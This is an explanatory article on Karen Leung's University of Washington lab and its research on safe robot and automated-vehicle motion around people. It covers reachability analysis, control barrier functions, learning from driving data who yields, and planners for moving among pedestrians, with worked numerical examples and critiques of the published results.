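# Karen Leung's research at the University of Washington on trustworthy robot autonomy

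## The lab's aims and the control theory it builds on

Karen Leung, an assistant professor in the University of Washington's aeronautics and astronautics department, runs the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Lab (CTRL). The lab develops methods for robots and automated vehicles that share space with people, such as a car changing lanes beside a human driver or a robot crossing a busy hospital corridor. These machines have to reach their destinations and avoid collisions without knowing what the people around them will do next. CTRL combines models learned from data with two older areas of mathematics, control theory and formal methods. Control theory is the study of how commands steer a physical system, and formal methods express requirements precisely enough for a computer to check them.

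Leung studied mathematics and aeronautical engineering at the University of Sydney before a doctorate at Stanford. According to her news page at the University of Washington, she defended her thesis in July 2021, joined NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research group that September and started at Washington in September 2022. Her Control and Trustworthy Robotics Lab (CTRL) opened the same month, taking over an existing group, the Autonomous Flight Systems Lab, according to the lab's *Official launch of CTRL*. The lab's early news includes a drone system for wilderness search and rescue. Her faculty page lists a part-time post at NVIDIA, in the same vehicle research group. Since 1 July 2025 she has directed the UW+Amazon Science Hub, which supports doctoral fellowships and joint research projects, as reported in the University of Washington College of Engineering's *Karen Leung appointed UW–Amazon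 Science Hub Director* (2025). The hub had helped to fund her lab at its start, and Amazon Science's *Amazon and University of Washington announce inaugural Science Hub faculty research awards* lists her among the first recipients.

Students lead much of the work at the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Lab. Isaac Remy, a doctoral student, models how people share the effort of avoiding one another. Jasper Geldenbott, then an undergraduate, developed a planner that moves a robot so that people can tell early what it will do. Kazuki Mizuta built a planner on a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into a plan step by step. Chris Hayner works on aircraft and landing vehicles, including how to keep landmarks in a sensor's view during flight. The lab lists papers by all four. Caleb Chang is the first author of a June 2026 preprint on extracting the behaviour that people with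 different goals have in common. Leung also co-authored two other preprints that the lab announced that month, both with first authors from outside the lab.

### What Leung means by safety

In a March 2026 interview with the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, *Karen explores how humans and robots can safely and effectively interact*, Leung said that geometry can identify a collision, but what counts as safe behaviour also depends on context, social norms and personal preference. She wants people to feel safe around robots as well as to be safe. A robot that speeds past someone's shoulder with ten centimetres to spare has avoided a collision but may still have frightened them. Collision counts are evidence of physical safety but provide very little evidence of whether people feel safe, so researchers have to ask them or find a measurement that tracks what they would answer.

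Leung divides the research into three directions. "Understanding safety" means learning from human demonstrations which ways of avoiding a collision people accept and prefer. "Modeling human behavior" covers predicting where people will move and how they coordinate. "Planning and control" turns those findings into algorithms that choose a robot's motion in real time.

In *Towards trusted human-centric robot autonomy*, Leung (2024) rejects wide safety margins as a solution because keeping far enough away from people conflicts with fluent interaction, yet people in crowds avoid each other with ease. She therefore wants to reconsider how engineers define safety, so that safe motion and fluent motion conflict less often.

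### An escape manoeuvre against any driver

The difficulty already appears in Leung's earlier work at Stanford, before CTRL existed. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) describe that work in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. They studied "traffic weaving", in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance, as at a motorway junction. Their automated car already had a planner that predicted the human driver's responses and updated the desired path about three times a second. Because the predictions were probabilities, a rare but dangerous move might carry little weight, and the planner updated too slowly to respond to a sudden swerve.

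The team put the safety check in the lower-level controller, which turns the path into steering and engine or brake force 100 times a second. That controller had to keep a collision-free escape manoeuvre available whatever the other driver did.

They used reachability analysis to find out when an escape exists. Forward reachability computes every state the other car could reach within some time, and the robot then plans to avoid all of them. Backward reachability starts from collisions and works back to every state from which the other driver could force a crash, however well the robot reacted.

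The forward method makes a robot too cautious because the region to avoid grows with every second of look-ahead, until it covers most of the road. It also ignores the robot's ability to see what the other car does and respond. Leung and colleagues chose the backward method because it takes those responses into account.

It takes a lot of computation. Seven numbers described the two cars' relative position, heading and motion, and a grid over them had about ten million points. An eight-core processor took roughly 70 hours to calculate a value, V, for every point. V can be read as the gap in metres that would eventually remain if the robot dodged perfectly and the other driver did everything possible to hit it. If V is positive, the robot can escape. The robot car stored the table of values and looked them up as it drove.

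While V stayed above a small buffer of 0.05, the car followed the planner's path. Once V fell to the buffer, the controller considered only commands that would keep V from falling further, whatever the other driver did, and chose the one that best fitted the plan. Earlier reachability controllers abandoned the plan at this point and switched to the most evasive command.

Leung and colleagues tested the controller on a full-scale car at a mean speed of about 8 m/s. For safety, the "other car" was either a virtual one that a person steered by joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. The human driver swerved carelessly towards the robot. A controller that only tracked the path did not react, while the switching controller braked hard and swerved far out of its lane. The new controller came close to the switching controller on safety, as measured by V, and to the path tracker on the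 forces passengers would feel. In a separate simulation, a controller that predicted the other car would hold its speed and heading hit that car when it curved across the lane.

These results support the claim that the method intervenes less for similar safety, but they do not establish a safety guarantee. The paper reports that V dipped below zero in every case, on the real car and in simulation. The main cause was that the 70-hour computation assumed the robot could set any steering angle at once, whereas the real car took about two seconds to turn its wheels from one limit to the other. In one run V fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A buffer larger than 0.5 might have given the steering time to catch up, but the robot could then never have completed the lane swap, even beside a considerate driver. The controller could also break the safety constraint at a penalty,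 so that its optimisation problem always had a solution.

The same system was too cautious in another way. Its model let the human-driven car change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. As a result, a driver who stayed in lane but slightly towards the robot's side could make the robot swerve away.

Each error came from an assumption about what a car can do. Assumptions about what the other driver will choose to do matter just as much, and engineers disagree about them. Leung's slides for a graduate course, *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy* (2024), arrange existing methods by what they assume about the other driver's choices. Reachability in its full form guards against every policy the other driver might follow, while NVIDIA's "safety force field" covers only some behaviours, such as hard braking. Commenting on the strict end of this range,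 Leung wrote that overly conservative assumptions "lead to impractical safety concepts".

### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

Much of CTRL's later work uses a lighter tool, the control barrier function (CBF). A CBF is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. It comes with a condition on how fast h may change:

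dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function, chosen by the designer, with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the system is far from danger and h is large. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks as the system gets closer to danger, and reaches zero at h = 0. If every safe state has an available command that satisfies the condition, a system that starts safe can stay safe indefinitely. Control theorists call such a set of safe states control invariant.

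A safety filter applies this condition to a robot that already has a plan. It takes the desired control, the command the robot would use if it had no one to avoid, and finds the closest command that meets the condition. If the desired control already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. In many cases the search is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve in milliseconds.

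Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a wall and must stay at least 1 m away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, its safety margin is h = d − 1, which falls at the robot's speed, v. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes v ≤ h. At d = 3 m the limit is 2 m/s, so the filter leaves a desired speed of 1 m/s unchanged. At d = 1.5 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, so the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. If the robot keeps driving at the limit, its margin shrinks from 0.5 m to about 0.18 m after one second and 0.07 m after two, but never reaches zero. With α(h) = 2h, the robot could still drive at 1 m/s at d = 1.5 m, so the choice of α determines how late it slows down.

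The guarantee rests on several assumptions, and the wall example can be altered to break each of them.

The function must be a valid CBF, meaning the robot's real brakes and motors can always carry out some command that satisfies the condition. In the example, the robot could change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is moving at 3 m/s when d = 1.5 m and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². It needs 2.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall, even though h = d − 1 was positive when it started to brake. A valid function for this robot must also subtract the braking distance.

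The model of the robot's motion must also be right. A filter with a wrong model can allow a command that the robot then carries out too slowly, as happened with the Stanford car's steering.

The last assumption is about how other people move. If the wall is replaced by a person walking towards the robot at speed w, the gap closes at v + w, and the limit on the robot's speed becomes h − w. If the robot assumes the worst and takes w to be a brisk 1.5 m/s, it may move forward only when the person is more than 2.5 m away, and at any shorter distance it has to back off. In a crowded corridor it would hardly ever advance. If it assumes that people always stop for it, it will sooner or later collide with someone who does not. The filter's mathematics cannot determine which value of w to use. In its work on responsibility allocation, CTRL tries to base that choice on evidence by estimating from data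 how much each party adjusts.

CBFs and reachability are closely related. In the same slides, Leung noted that the value function from a reachability computation is a valid CBF. Reachability derives this function by exhaustive calculation, and the computation required grows so steeply with each added variable that seven were already difficult to handle in 2020. A CBF can instead come from an engineer's insight or a learning algorithm, which takes far less computation, but someone must then show that it is valid.

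### The "safety landscape" and eye-tracking projects

Two grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) extend this work to the social side of safety. The larger, a five-year CAREER award for early-career researchers, is worth $652,065 and runs from 15 June 2025 to 31 May 2030, according to NSF's *CAREER* award record. It funds Leung's research on what she calls the "safety landscape", meaning how context, the history of an interaction, social norms and human demonstrations shape people's sense of what is safe. *Professor Karen Leung received NSF CAREER Award*, from the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Lab, presents the project as a continuation of the lab's research on CBFs, interaction-aware planning and responsibility.

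The project has three parts. In the first, Leung will design ways to collect data on how people behave when an interaction is close to becoming unsafe. Ordinary recordings contain few such moments because people mostly stay far from danger. The second part uses control theory to build models of these encounters that a regulator could interpret. The third develops control strategies that weigh a robot's effect on people's safety along with the robot's own safety, as Sprague (2025) described in *Karen Leung wins NSF CAREER Award to build autonomous systems*.

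Leung plans to evaluate the project using public datasets of human navigation, simulations with people in the loop and real-world tests at a hospital research facility, according to the NSF abstract. Leung's partner for the hospital work is Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. Leung named the project in the March 2026 IEEE RAS interview when asked what came next.

The second grant, of $300,000, concerns differences between individuals. Leung holds it with Anat Caspi, who directs the university's Taskar Center for Accessible Technology. "What makes one person perfectly comfortable might make another quite nervous," Leung said in *Eye-tracking for tailored autonomy* (Sprague, 2025). Most automated systems use one fixed set of safety margins, which will seem timid to some users and alarming to others. As an alternative, the researchers describe a self-driving wheelchair that learns how much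 room its user likes to leave around other pedestrians but never goes below a basic safety standard.

Volunteers in the study wear glasses that record where they look and a hard hat with sensors that record their movement. Kyshawn Warren, one of three students Sprague named on the project, combines the gaze data with the camera images to work out which objects a person treats as critical to their safety, then tracks those objects while they stay in view. In April 2025, Warren described the next step as putting the results and a path-planning algorithm on a machine such as a wheelchair. The article describes aims and methods but reports no findings. The hardest step may be inferring comfort from gaze, since a person can stare at an approaching robot out of worry or curiosity, and the glasses record the same thing either way.

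## Learning from driving data who gives way

Drivers usually expect each other to help avoid a crash. In *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024) tried to measure how drivers divide that effort. They define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired control to keep an interaction safe.

### A weight on each agent's adjustment

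The model applies one safety filter to all the agents together. It looks for the commands u1, u2 and so on that minimise

γ1(u1 − u1,desired)² + γ2(u2 − u2,desired)² + …

while meeting a single CBF condition for the whole group. The weights γ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and together they form the responsibility allocation. A large γ makes an agent's departures expensive, so most of the adjustment falls to the others. A higher γ therefore means less responsibility, which is easy to misread.

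A one-dimensional example from the paper shows the arithmetic. Two agents on a line choose their velocities directly and must stay at least 1 unit apart. Agent 1 is at x1 = 0 and agent 2 at x2 = 2. The CBF is b = (x1 − x2)² − 1, which equals 3 here, and it changes at the rate 2(x1 − x2)(u1 − u2) = −4(u1 − u2). With α(b) = b, the condition db/dt ≥ −b becomes

u1 − u2 ≤ 0.75

The left-hand side is the speed at which the gap closes. Agent 1's desired velocity is 1 and agent 2's is −1, which gives a closing speed of 2, so together they must reduce it by 1.25.

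Suppose the weights are 0.8 for agent 1 and 0.2 for agent 2. The total penalty is smallest when agent 2 adjusts four times as much as agent 1, because a little more adjustment by either agent would then add the same penalty. Agent 1 slows from 1 to 0.75, and agent 2 slows from 1 to 0. With equal weights, the two would approach each other at 0.375 each.

This calculation leaves out limits on the commands and two terms in the full model. One is a small penalty on large commands, which keeps the solution unique when an agent's weight is zero. The other is a heavily penalized slack variable, which allows the model to violate the safety condition. With slack, a robot's controller could no longer guarantee safety, but Remy and colleagues accept this because they use the filter to describe how people behave.

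### Working back from commands to weights

Recordings of traffic contain the commands but not the weights. The method starts with a guess at the weights, runs the filter, compares its output with what the drivers did and corrects the guess. In the example, suppose agent 1 actually moves at 0.75 and agent 2 stands still. With equal weights, the filter predicts 0.375 and −0.375, which are both too low. Raising γ1 raises both predictions, and the squared error is 3.125(γ1 − 0.8)². Gradient descent follows the slope of this curve downhill. With a step size of 0.1, it moves γ1 from 0.5 to about 0.69, then to 0.76, and on towards 0.8.

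Real interactions have no such simple formula. But the filter is usually a quadratic program, and existing software can calculate the gradients of its solution with respect to the weights for many recorded moments in parallel. Responsibility also depends on the situation, so Remy and colleagues use a small neural network that takes the cars' relative position and velocity, r, and outputs the weights. They use the same gradients to train the network.

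They built one rule into it. If two cars trade places, their weights should trade places too, because it makes no difference which car an analyst labels number 1. In symbols, γ1(r) + γ1(−r) = 1. The network satisfies this by computing

γ1(r) = ½[1 + tanh(φ(r) − φ(−r))]

where φ is its raw output. Exchanging the cars flips the sign inside the tanh, so the two weights always add up to 1. After training on a single recorded lane swap, this network gave consistent answers with the cars exchanged. An unconstrained network did so only approximately, and only after the team added copies of the data with the cars' roles reversed. For larger groups the general version of the rule runs through every ordering of the other agents, 120 of them in a group of six, so it soon becomes too expensive.

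The first tests used artificial data. The team generated 128 random situations for each of two systems, one with two agents on a line and one with six agents accelerating in a plane. They ran the filter with chosen weights, added noise to its output and tried to recover the weights. The algorithm's estimates quickly converged on the true values, even when the two agents' weights changed over time. Because the filter itself produced the data, these tests do not show whether people behave like the filter.

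### Two drivers swapping lanes

The human data come from a driving simulator in which pairs of people performed the "traffic weaving" lane swap from Leung's Stanford experiments. Unlike at a roundabout, no explicit rule determines who goes first, so the drivers had to work it out between themselves. According to the research page of the Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab, Schmerling, Leung and colleagues used recordings of human pairs in 2018 to learn probabilities for a driver's next actions.

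In recordings where one car started behind the other at a higher speed and overtook it, the model gave the faster car a much larger γ, meaning that the slower car did most of the yielding. Training on the whole dataset produced a similar result, because drivers who approached from behind at a higher speed tended to overtake.

When the cars started level at the same speed, either driver might go first, and the model returned an equal split. This is reasonable at the start, when little distinguishes the cars, but the model returned the same split for every relative position and speed, even when one car was well ahead. The model can output only one allocation for each situation. If the left-hand driver yields in half of the recordings and the right-hand driver in the other half, a 50:50 split can give the smallest average error without matching any recording.

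All these estimates depend on desired controls, which nobody recorded, so Remy and colleagues wrote a rule for them by hand. The rule sets each car's desired steering towards the centre of the other lane, more sharply the further the car has travelled. It assumes that a car that is behind should hold its speed and that a car that is ahead should accelerate, especially if the other is closing in. A slower car that keeps its speed while another passes therefore counts as making a concession, but an overtaking car at steady speed does not. Part of the finding that slower cars yield may come from this rule.

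In the one-dimensional example, suppose agent 1 again moves at 0.75 and agent 2 stands still, but agent 2 had wanted to move at only −0.25. Each has then given up 0.25, so their weights are equal. The same motion can therefore imply a four-fifths share or an equal one, depending on agent 2's desired control, which no sensor can measure. An older line of research estimates how much weight drivers give to one another's welfare, which requires knowing everyone's objectives. Requiring only desired controls makes that problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Remy and colleagues proposed learning desired controls from data as a next step.

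Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) revisited the equal split in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*. Their new model predicts a probability distribution over allocations, so it can treat "the left-hand driver yields" and "the right-hand driver yields" as separate possibilities. On synthetic data with two equally likely, opposite allocations, it recovered both. The earlier method enforced safety in groups only for the least safe pair of agents, and they corrected this by giving the new filter a condition for every pair.

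For real traffic, the team used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection, considering up to six cars at a time. Nobody can observe the true weights, so the team checked the motion that the learned weights implied. Over one second, the predicted positions were off by 0.18 to 0.22 m on average, depending on how the weights were constrained, compared with 0.41 m when every car was assumed to follow its desired control. Describing traffic in terms of yielding made the predictions somewhat less accurate than predicting commands directly. A similar network that did so, with no safety filter, had an average error of 0.14 m and strayed more than a metre from the true path in 1.3% of cases, compared with 9 to 10% for the responsibility models.

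The results for one encounter at the intersection matched intuition. The car that arrived first kept a high γ throughout, while a car waiting for it did more of the adjusting. But most cars in the recordings held a steady speed, and two of the five versions of the model gave every car the same weight in every scene.

### Dividing the constraint, or narrowing the threat

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already tried a different division in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, splitting the safety condition itself so that each agent has its own limit. Ryan Cosner, of the California Institute of Technology, did this work during an internship at NVIDIA, with Leung as a co-author. Each agent's limit is an equal share of the CBF condition, tightened or loosened by a correction that the paper also calls γ. Here a positive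 γ means more responsibility, the opposite of Remy's convention.

In the one-dimensional example, an equal division requires u1 ≤ 0.375 and u2 ≥ −0.375. Corrections of −1.5 for agent 1 and 1.5 for agent 2 change these limits to u1 ≤ 0.75 and u2 ≥ 0, which permits the same outcome as Remy's weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Cosner and colleagues proved that the group stays safe if the corrections add up to zero or more and every agent keeps to its own limit. A robot can check its limit without knowing what the others will choose, so the method suits a safety filter. However, the guarantee requires human drivers to keep to their limits too, even though they have never seen them.

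The team learned the corrections from recordings of Boston traffic in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The recordings do not show whether a driver who hangs back wanted to or had to, which is similar to the desired-control problem. The team therefore favoured the strictest limits that the recorded driving still satisfied. The resulting network gave the car behind more responsibility than the car in front, and made a car stopped at an intersection responsible for not interfering with one already crossing.

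They then tested the filter in 120 simulated ten-second scenarios, with a driving controller that accelerated too much. The rate of safety violations was 0.83% with both the learned limits and a worst-case filter, and 2.5% with an equal division. If these are percentages of the scenarios, they amount to one violation for each of the first two methods and three for the last, too few to rank the methods on safety. The drawbacks of worst-case assumptions are clearer. Real drivers broke the worst-case limit in 44% of the validation data, compared with 9.5% for the learned limits and 8.1% for the equal ones. The car with the worst-case filter also covered less distance and spent almost three times as long off the road as the car with the learned limits.

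In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, which appeared at a conference in 2023, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) kept the worst-case reasoning of reachability but assumed a narrower range of actions by the other driver. From the lane-swapping recordings, all of them collision-free, they learned how quickly drivers let themselves approach danger. The robot then prepares for the worst "responsible" driver, one who may do anything that leaves the robot at least one command satisfying the learned condition. The robot has to find and use that command, so avoiding the crash is still up to the robot. They left how to share that responsibility to future work.

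The narrower assumption gave the robot little extra freedom. Over a two-second horizon, ordinary worst-case reachability classed 10.9% of the possible states as unsafe, and the learned version classed 9.8%. On recordings of real highway traffic, the average safety value rose only from 4.30 to 4.42. Two seconds may be too short for reasonable and malicious drivers to differ much in where they can get to.

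### Whether yielding shows what drivers ought to do

The methods measure what drivers did, and they can give opposite results. In the Boston data, the car behind had more responsibility. Remy and colleagues likewise give "the agent behind should yield to the agent in front" as an example of expert knowledge. Yet in their simulator data on lane swapping, the faster car came from behind and the slower one made way, so a robot that learned from those data would expect slower drivers to yield. The driving tasks and definitions of responsibility differ, so both findings may be accurate.

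There is still good reason to learn from drivers' behaviour, because drivers coordinate by expecting others to do what they usually do, and many encounters have no written rule. A robot that followed a fairer rule could cause a collision if nobody else expected it.

But people also yield because they have no choice. When a careful driver brakes to avoid a crash with a reckless one, the model assigns high responsibility to the careful driver and low responsibility to the reckless one. Over enough such encounters, the model starts to treat drivers who push in as having the right of way. Training only on safe trips does not solve this, since a trip may have ended safely only because the careful driver braked.

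Assigning blame raises the same difficulty. Cosner and colleagues analysed a crash in which one car turned onto a road in front of another. The turning car had more responsibility at first, but the two cars' shares became similar as it entered the lane. Meanwhile, the car already on the road kept accelerating and broke its own limit by much more. The researchers judged the turn irresponsible but the accelerating driver "ultimately culpable", and acknowledged that this reading was subjective. Someone who thinks right of way should outweigh later mistakes could accept all the numbers and still blame the turning driver.

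Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, list the choices a designer makes in a reachability analysis: how the other agents react, which commands they may use and what counts as unsafe. Data can inform the allowed commands, but someone still has to decide whether common behaviour is acceptable. A sensible compromise is to use learned allocations of responsibility to predict what people will do, and to set the robot's own duties separately, by law or policy. Cosner's formulation allows this, because a robot can take on more than its learned share without weakening the safety proof, provided it can still carry out the stricter commands.

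### Finding the encounters that matter

Steady driving contains little evidence about who yields, as the intersection recordings showed. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the informative moments. NVIDIA led the project, and Leung was a co-author. Surprise potential estimates how much other road users would change their movements if one car had behaved differently. A prediction model forecasts everyone's motion, then forecasts it again with that car's behaviour altered. The score is the distance between the two forecasts.

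The team compared many versions on nuScenes. The best one gave the car alternative pasts made from short pieces of real driving, such as a left turn or a lane change. It then measured the difference between the resulting futures with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one probability distribution into another.

To check the scores against human judgement, the team had five annotators each pick the more interactive scenario in 1,000 pairs. The team then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to rank the validation set. The best surprise measure had a rank correlation above 0.82 with that ranking, while simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest car, stayed below 0.3. These correlations measure agreement with a model of the annotators rather than with the annotators themselves. The reward model and the surprise measure both use a motion-prediction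 framework, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

Two planners, one rule-based and one learned, came closer to collision in scenarios with higher scores. Training a planner with moderately more high-scoring scenarios improved its accuracy and safety measures, but emphasizing them too strongly made it overfit to a few hard cases. The scores can be used to identify encounters in which drivers affect one another, but not to determine which driver should have given way.

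### Separating shared behaviour from individual goals

Drivers with different destinations still have habits in common, such as avoiding crashes, and those habits are a plausible place to look for norms. Chang, Win Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, try to extract them with a method called General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID). Caleb Chang and Davin Win Kyi worked with Leung and Natasha Jaques, also at the University of Washington. GRID starts from each agent's reward function, a score for every action in every situation, and splits it into two parts:

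total reward = general reward + specific reward

The general part is the same for everyone. The specific part also depends on a short list of numbers that identifies the agent.

One neural network learns the general part of the reward and another learns the agent-specific part, and training requires their sum to reproduce the agent's actual reward. Because the specific network could fit the whole reward and leave the general network at zero, Chang and colleagues made the specific network much smaller and added a training term that favours the general part. A third network must recover the agent's identifying numbers from its behaviour and predicted reward, which ties the specific part to that agent. In a simple test, three agents had the rewards cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x, and GRID recovered the shared cosine up to a constant. When the team removed the extra term and made the two networks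 equally large, the general reward fell to zero.

The driving test used a four-lane simulator. The demonstrators were three software agents that shared the goals of driving fast and avoiding crashes, but each preferred a different lane. The team then trained a new driver, the GRID driver, on the general reward alone. It lasted 37.9 steps on average, compared with 33.0 for the demonstrators. Drivers trained with two standard methods did worse: behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrators' actions, averaged 31.7 steps, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers one reward for all of them, averaged 30.4. The GRID driver also used the lanes almost evenly, while the other two trained drivers favoured the middle one of the three preferred lanes.

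The team next retrained each driver to prefer the fourth lane, which no demonstrator had wanted. The GRID driver spent 35% of the maximum episode length there, compared with 27% for cloning and 19% for the inferred reward. A driver first trained to prefer one wrong lane reached 30%, within the statistical uncertainty of GRID's result, so starting from a single clear bias apparently didn't hinder retraining much.

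The comparison favours GRID in one respect, because GRID received the demonstrators' rewards while the other two methods had to learn from behaviour. To use GRID with human drivers, someone would first have to infer their rewards, which would again require separating what the drivers wanted from what the traffic forced on them. Drivers can also share a bad norm. If every demonstrator liked to tailgate, GRID would include tailgating in the general reward.

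## Planning a robot's path among pedestrians

A robot that can predict who will give way still has to choose a path. Corridors have no lanes, so two people walking towards each other have to settle within a few seconds who passes on which side, and sometimes both step the same way. CTRL's first planner for this setting makes the robot turn early so that an oncoming person can see which side it will take.

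### Turning early to show intent

Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the fact that pedestrians also want to avoid a collision. A robot therefore doesn't need a perfect forecast of what a person will do, as long as the person can tell what the robot will do. Roboticists call motion legible when an observer can infer the robot's intention from it early.

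The planner is a standard trajectory optimiser with a few additions. Every 0.1 seconds it searches for the commands over the next 2.5 seconds that minimise a cost function combining control effort and distance from the goal. The robot carries out the first command, then the planner runs again. A markup factor μ multiplies the cost at step t by μ^t. With μ = 1.05, the value in the main experiments, an action one second ahead is weighted 1.63 times as heavily as the same action now, and one at the end of the plan more than three times as heavily. If the robot has to turn at some point, turning now therefore adds the least to the total cost. Many planning methods instead discount future costs.

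An inconvenience budget stops the robot from going too far out of its way:

inconvenience = (cost of planned path − cost of ideal path) / cost of ideal path

The ideal path is the one the robot would take if nobody were there. A path's cost combines the distances between successive positions, changes in velocity and the distance left to the goal. If the ideal path has a cost of 10 and the budget is 0.2, the planned path may have a cost of at most 12, which rules out a wide swerve with a cost of 13. The designer chooses the budget, whereas the lab's work on responsibility allocation estimates such limits from data. Because the planner recalculates the ideal path from the robot's current position at every step, the budget limits each new plan but not the total detour over an encounter.

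The robot's best path and the person's best path depend on each other, so the planner uses iterated best response. It first assumes that the person will walk their own ideal path and finds the robot's best path around them. Then it holds the robot's path fixed, works out how the person would respond, and repeats the exchange three times. This requires a model of how the person moves and where they are going. Geldenbott and Leung gave the planner the simulated person's goal, which a real robot would have to guess.

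Collision avoidance is a soft constraint, so a plan may bring the robot within 1 m of the person, at a penalty. This keeps the optimisation problem solvable. The penalty falls by 2% with each step into the future, because the planner's model of the person will not match what they do. The inconvenience budget is a hard constraint. When the robot cannot keep both its distance and its budget, the planner lets it come closer than 1 m, which seems the wrong priority for a safety-critical machine. Geldenbott and Leung note that a safety filter could be added, but leave that outside their study.

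They simulated five-second encounters in which a robot and a person approached each other almost head-on, and compared the planner with four others:

- The social force model, which treats goals as attracting people and obstacles as repelling them, moved the robot aside too late, and the person had to swerve.
- A reachability controller that assumed the person would keep a constant velocity often froze, again leaving the person to do most of the avoiding.
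- An optimiser that did not anticipate the person's reactions turned sharply and often got in the way.
- Iterated best response without the markup or the budget was indecisive, and in one example the person swayed back and forth before passing.

The new planner kept the robot and pedestrian at least 1 m apart. The optimiser that ignored reactions let them get closer in a few cases, even though its collision penalty was heavier (a weight of 1,000 against 150). The paper gives most of these results as box plots, with few exact figures. The new planner performed similarly to plain iterated best response, but with less variation or a more even split of the effort. That comparison changed the markup, the budget and the collision penalty together, so it cannot separate their effects. In a test that varied only the markup, the robot turned faster as the markup rose.

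Planning took about 67 milliseconds per step, and 71 with four bystanders added. The planner treats bystanders as obstacles moving at constant velocity, and someone has to decide in advance who counts as a bystander. In another test, the planner ran ten times a second on a laptop while a person moved through the simulation in first-person view, which showed that the method is fast enough to use. The paper does not report how early people recognised the robot's intention, so the evidence for legibility is that the robot turned early.

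### Generating commands from noise

A hand-written cost function includes only the features of walking that its designer thought of. In *CoBL-Diffusion*, Mizuta and Leung (2024) trained a diffusion model on 276,874 eight-second recordings of pedestrians so that the robot's motion would resemble a pedestrian's.

Diffuser, an earlier diffusion planner, generates positions and commands together, and the commands may not produce those positions. CoBL-Diffusion generates only the commands and calculates the resulting positions with a model of the robot's dynamics. The safety check uses both, so they need to match.

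After each denoising step, the program computes the path and checks two conditions at every moment along it. The first is the CBF condition for the nearest person. The second comes from a control Lyapunov function, the goal-reaching counterpart of a CBF, and requires the squared distance to the goal to keep shrinking fast enough. The program uses each condition's reward to adjust the command only where that condition fails, shifting it in the direction that improves the condition. The network then removes more noise, and the cycle repeats.

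A safety filter, by contrast, cut the speed of the robot driving towards a wall from 1 m/s to the permitted 0.5 m/s at once. Guidance with a coefficient of 0.3, which Mizuta and Leung used for the safety reward, would cut it only to 0.7 m/s. The next denoising step could raise it again, because the network pulls commands towards what pedestrians did in the training data. Many repetitions make a safe plan likely, but nothing enforces one, and the final operation is a denoising step with no check after it. Mizuta and Leung chose guidance because solving a quadratic program for every moment at every denoising step would be slow. In a later paper, they acknowledge that such rewards do not guarantee that a plan meets its constraints.

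Leung and her colleagues tested the planner against a single obstacle coming straight at the robot, and then in 200 runs to eight different goals in a recorded scene with eight pedestrians. In both tests, they gave the planner the future path of each obstacle or pedestrian.

| Planner | One obstacle: collisions | Distance from goal (m) | Largest velocity change (m/s) | Crowd: collisions | Distance from goal (m) | Largest velocity change (m/s) |
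|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBL-Diffusion | 0% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| No goal reward | 6% | 1.36 | 2.01 | 20.0% | 3.60 | 1.66 |
| Discrete-time rewards | 8% | 0.18 | 0.53 | 48.0% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Distance reward instead of CBF | 4% | 0.13 | 0.60 | 42.5% | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| No extra weight on settling early commands | – | – | – | 8.5% | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| CBF filter on a straight path | 0% | 0.13 | 10.78 | 62.5% | 0.07 | 4.98 |
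| Velocity obstacles | 0% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0% | 0.31 | 1.78 |
| Diffuser with CBF filter | 0% | 2.06 | 0.78 | 29% | 7.94 | 1.74 |

The velocity obstacle method, a geometric technique from the 1990s, had no collisions in the crowd test and finished slightly closer to the goal than CoBL-Diffusion. CoBL-Diffusion's advantage is smoother motion. It is also sensitive to how its rewards are weighted. Its discrete-time version collided in almost half of the crowd runs, even though it should suit a simulation that advances in steps. Mizuta and Leung suspect that this version's goal reward was too strong. For the standard version, they had reduced the goal weight from 0.1 to 0.01 before the crowd test.

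A "collision" in the crowd meant coming within 0.7 m of someone, which the recorded pedestrians did in 74.5% of their walks. The collision rates therefore measure how well a planner keeps a chosen distance, and people evidently accept a smaller one.

The low collision rate also depended on the planner knowing the pedestrians' future paths. When it knew them for only the next two seconds and then assumed constant velocity, the rate rose to 4%. When it knew only the pedestrians' current positions and velocities, as a real robot would, it collided in 39 of 200 runs (19.5%). Generating a plan took 4.8 seconds on average, during which someone walking at 1.3 m/s would cover more than 6 m.

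In *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning*, Mizuta and Leung (2025) sped up planning by replacing diffusion with flow matching, which learns a velocity field that turns noise into a finished plan in far fewer steps. A second stage simulates many random variations on each plan and averages them, giving the better ones more weight. The planner refines promising candidates separately because averaging a path that passes a person on the left with one that passes on the right would send the robot straight at them. It then picks the best path, which becomes the starting point for the next round. The safety reward includes Geldenbott's markup factor.

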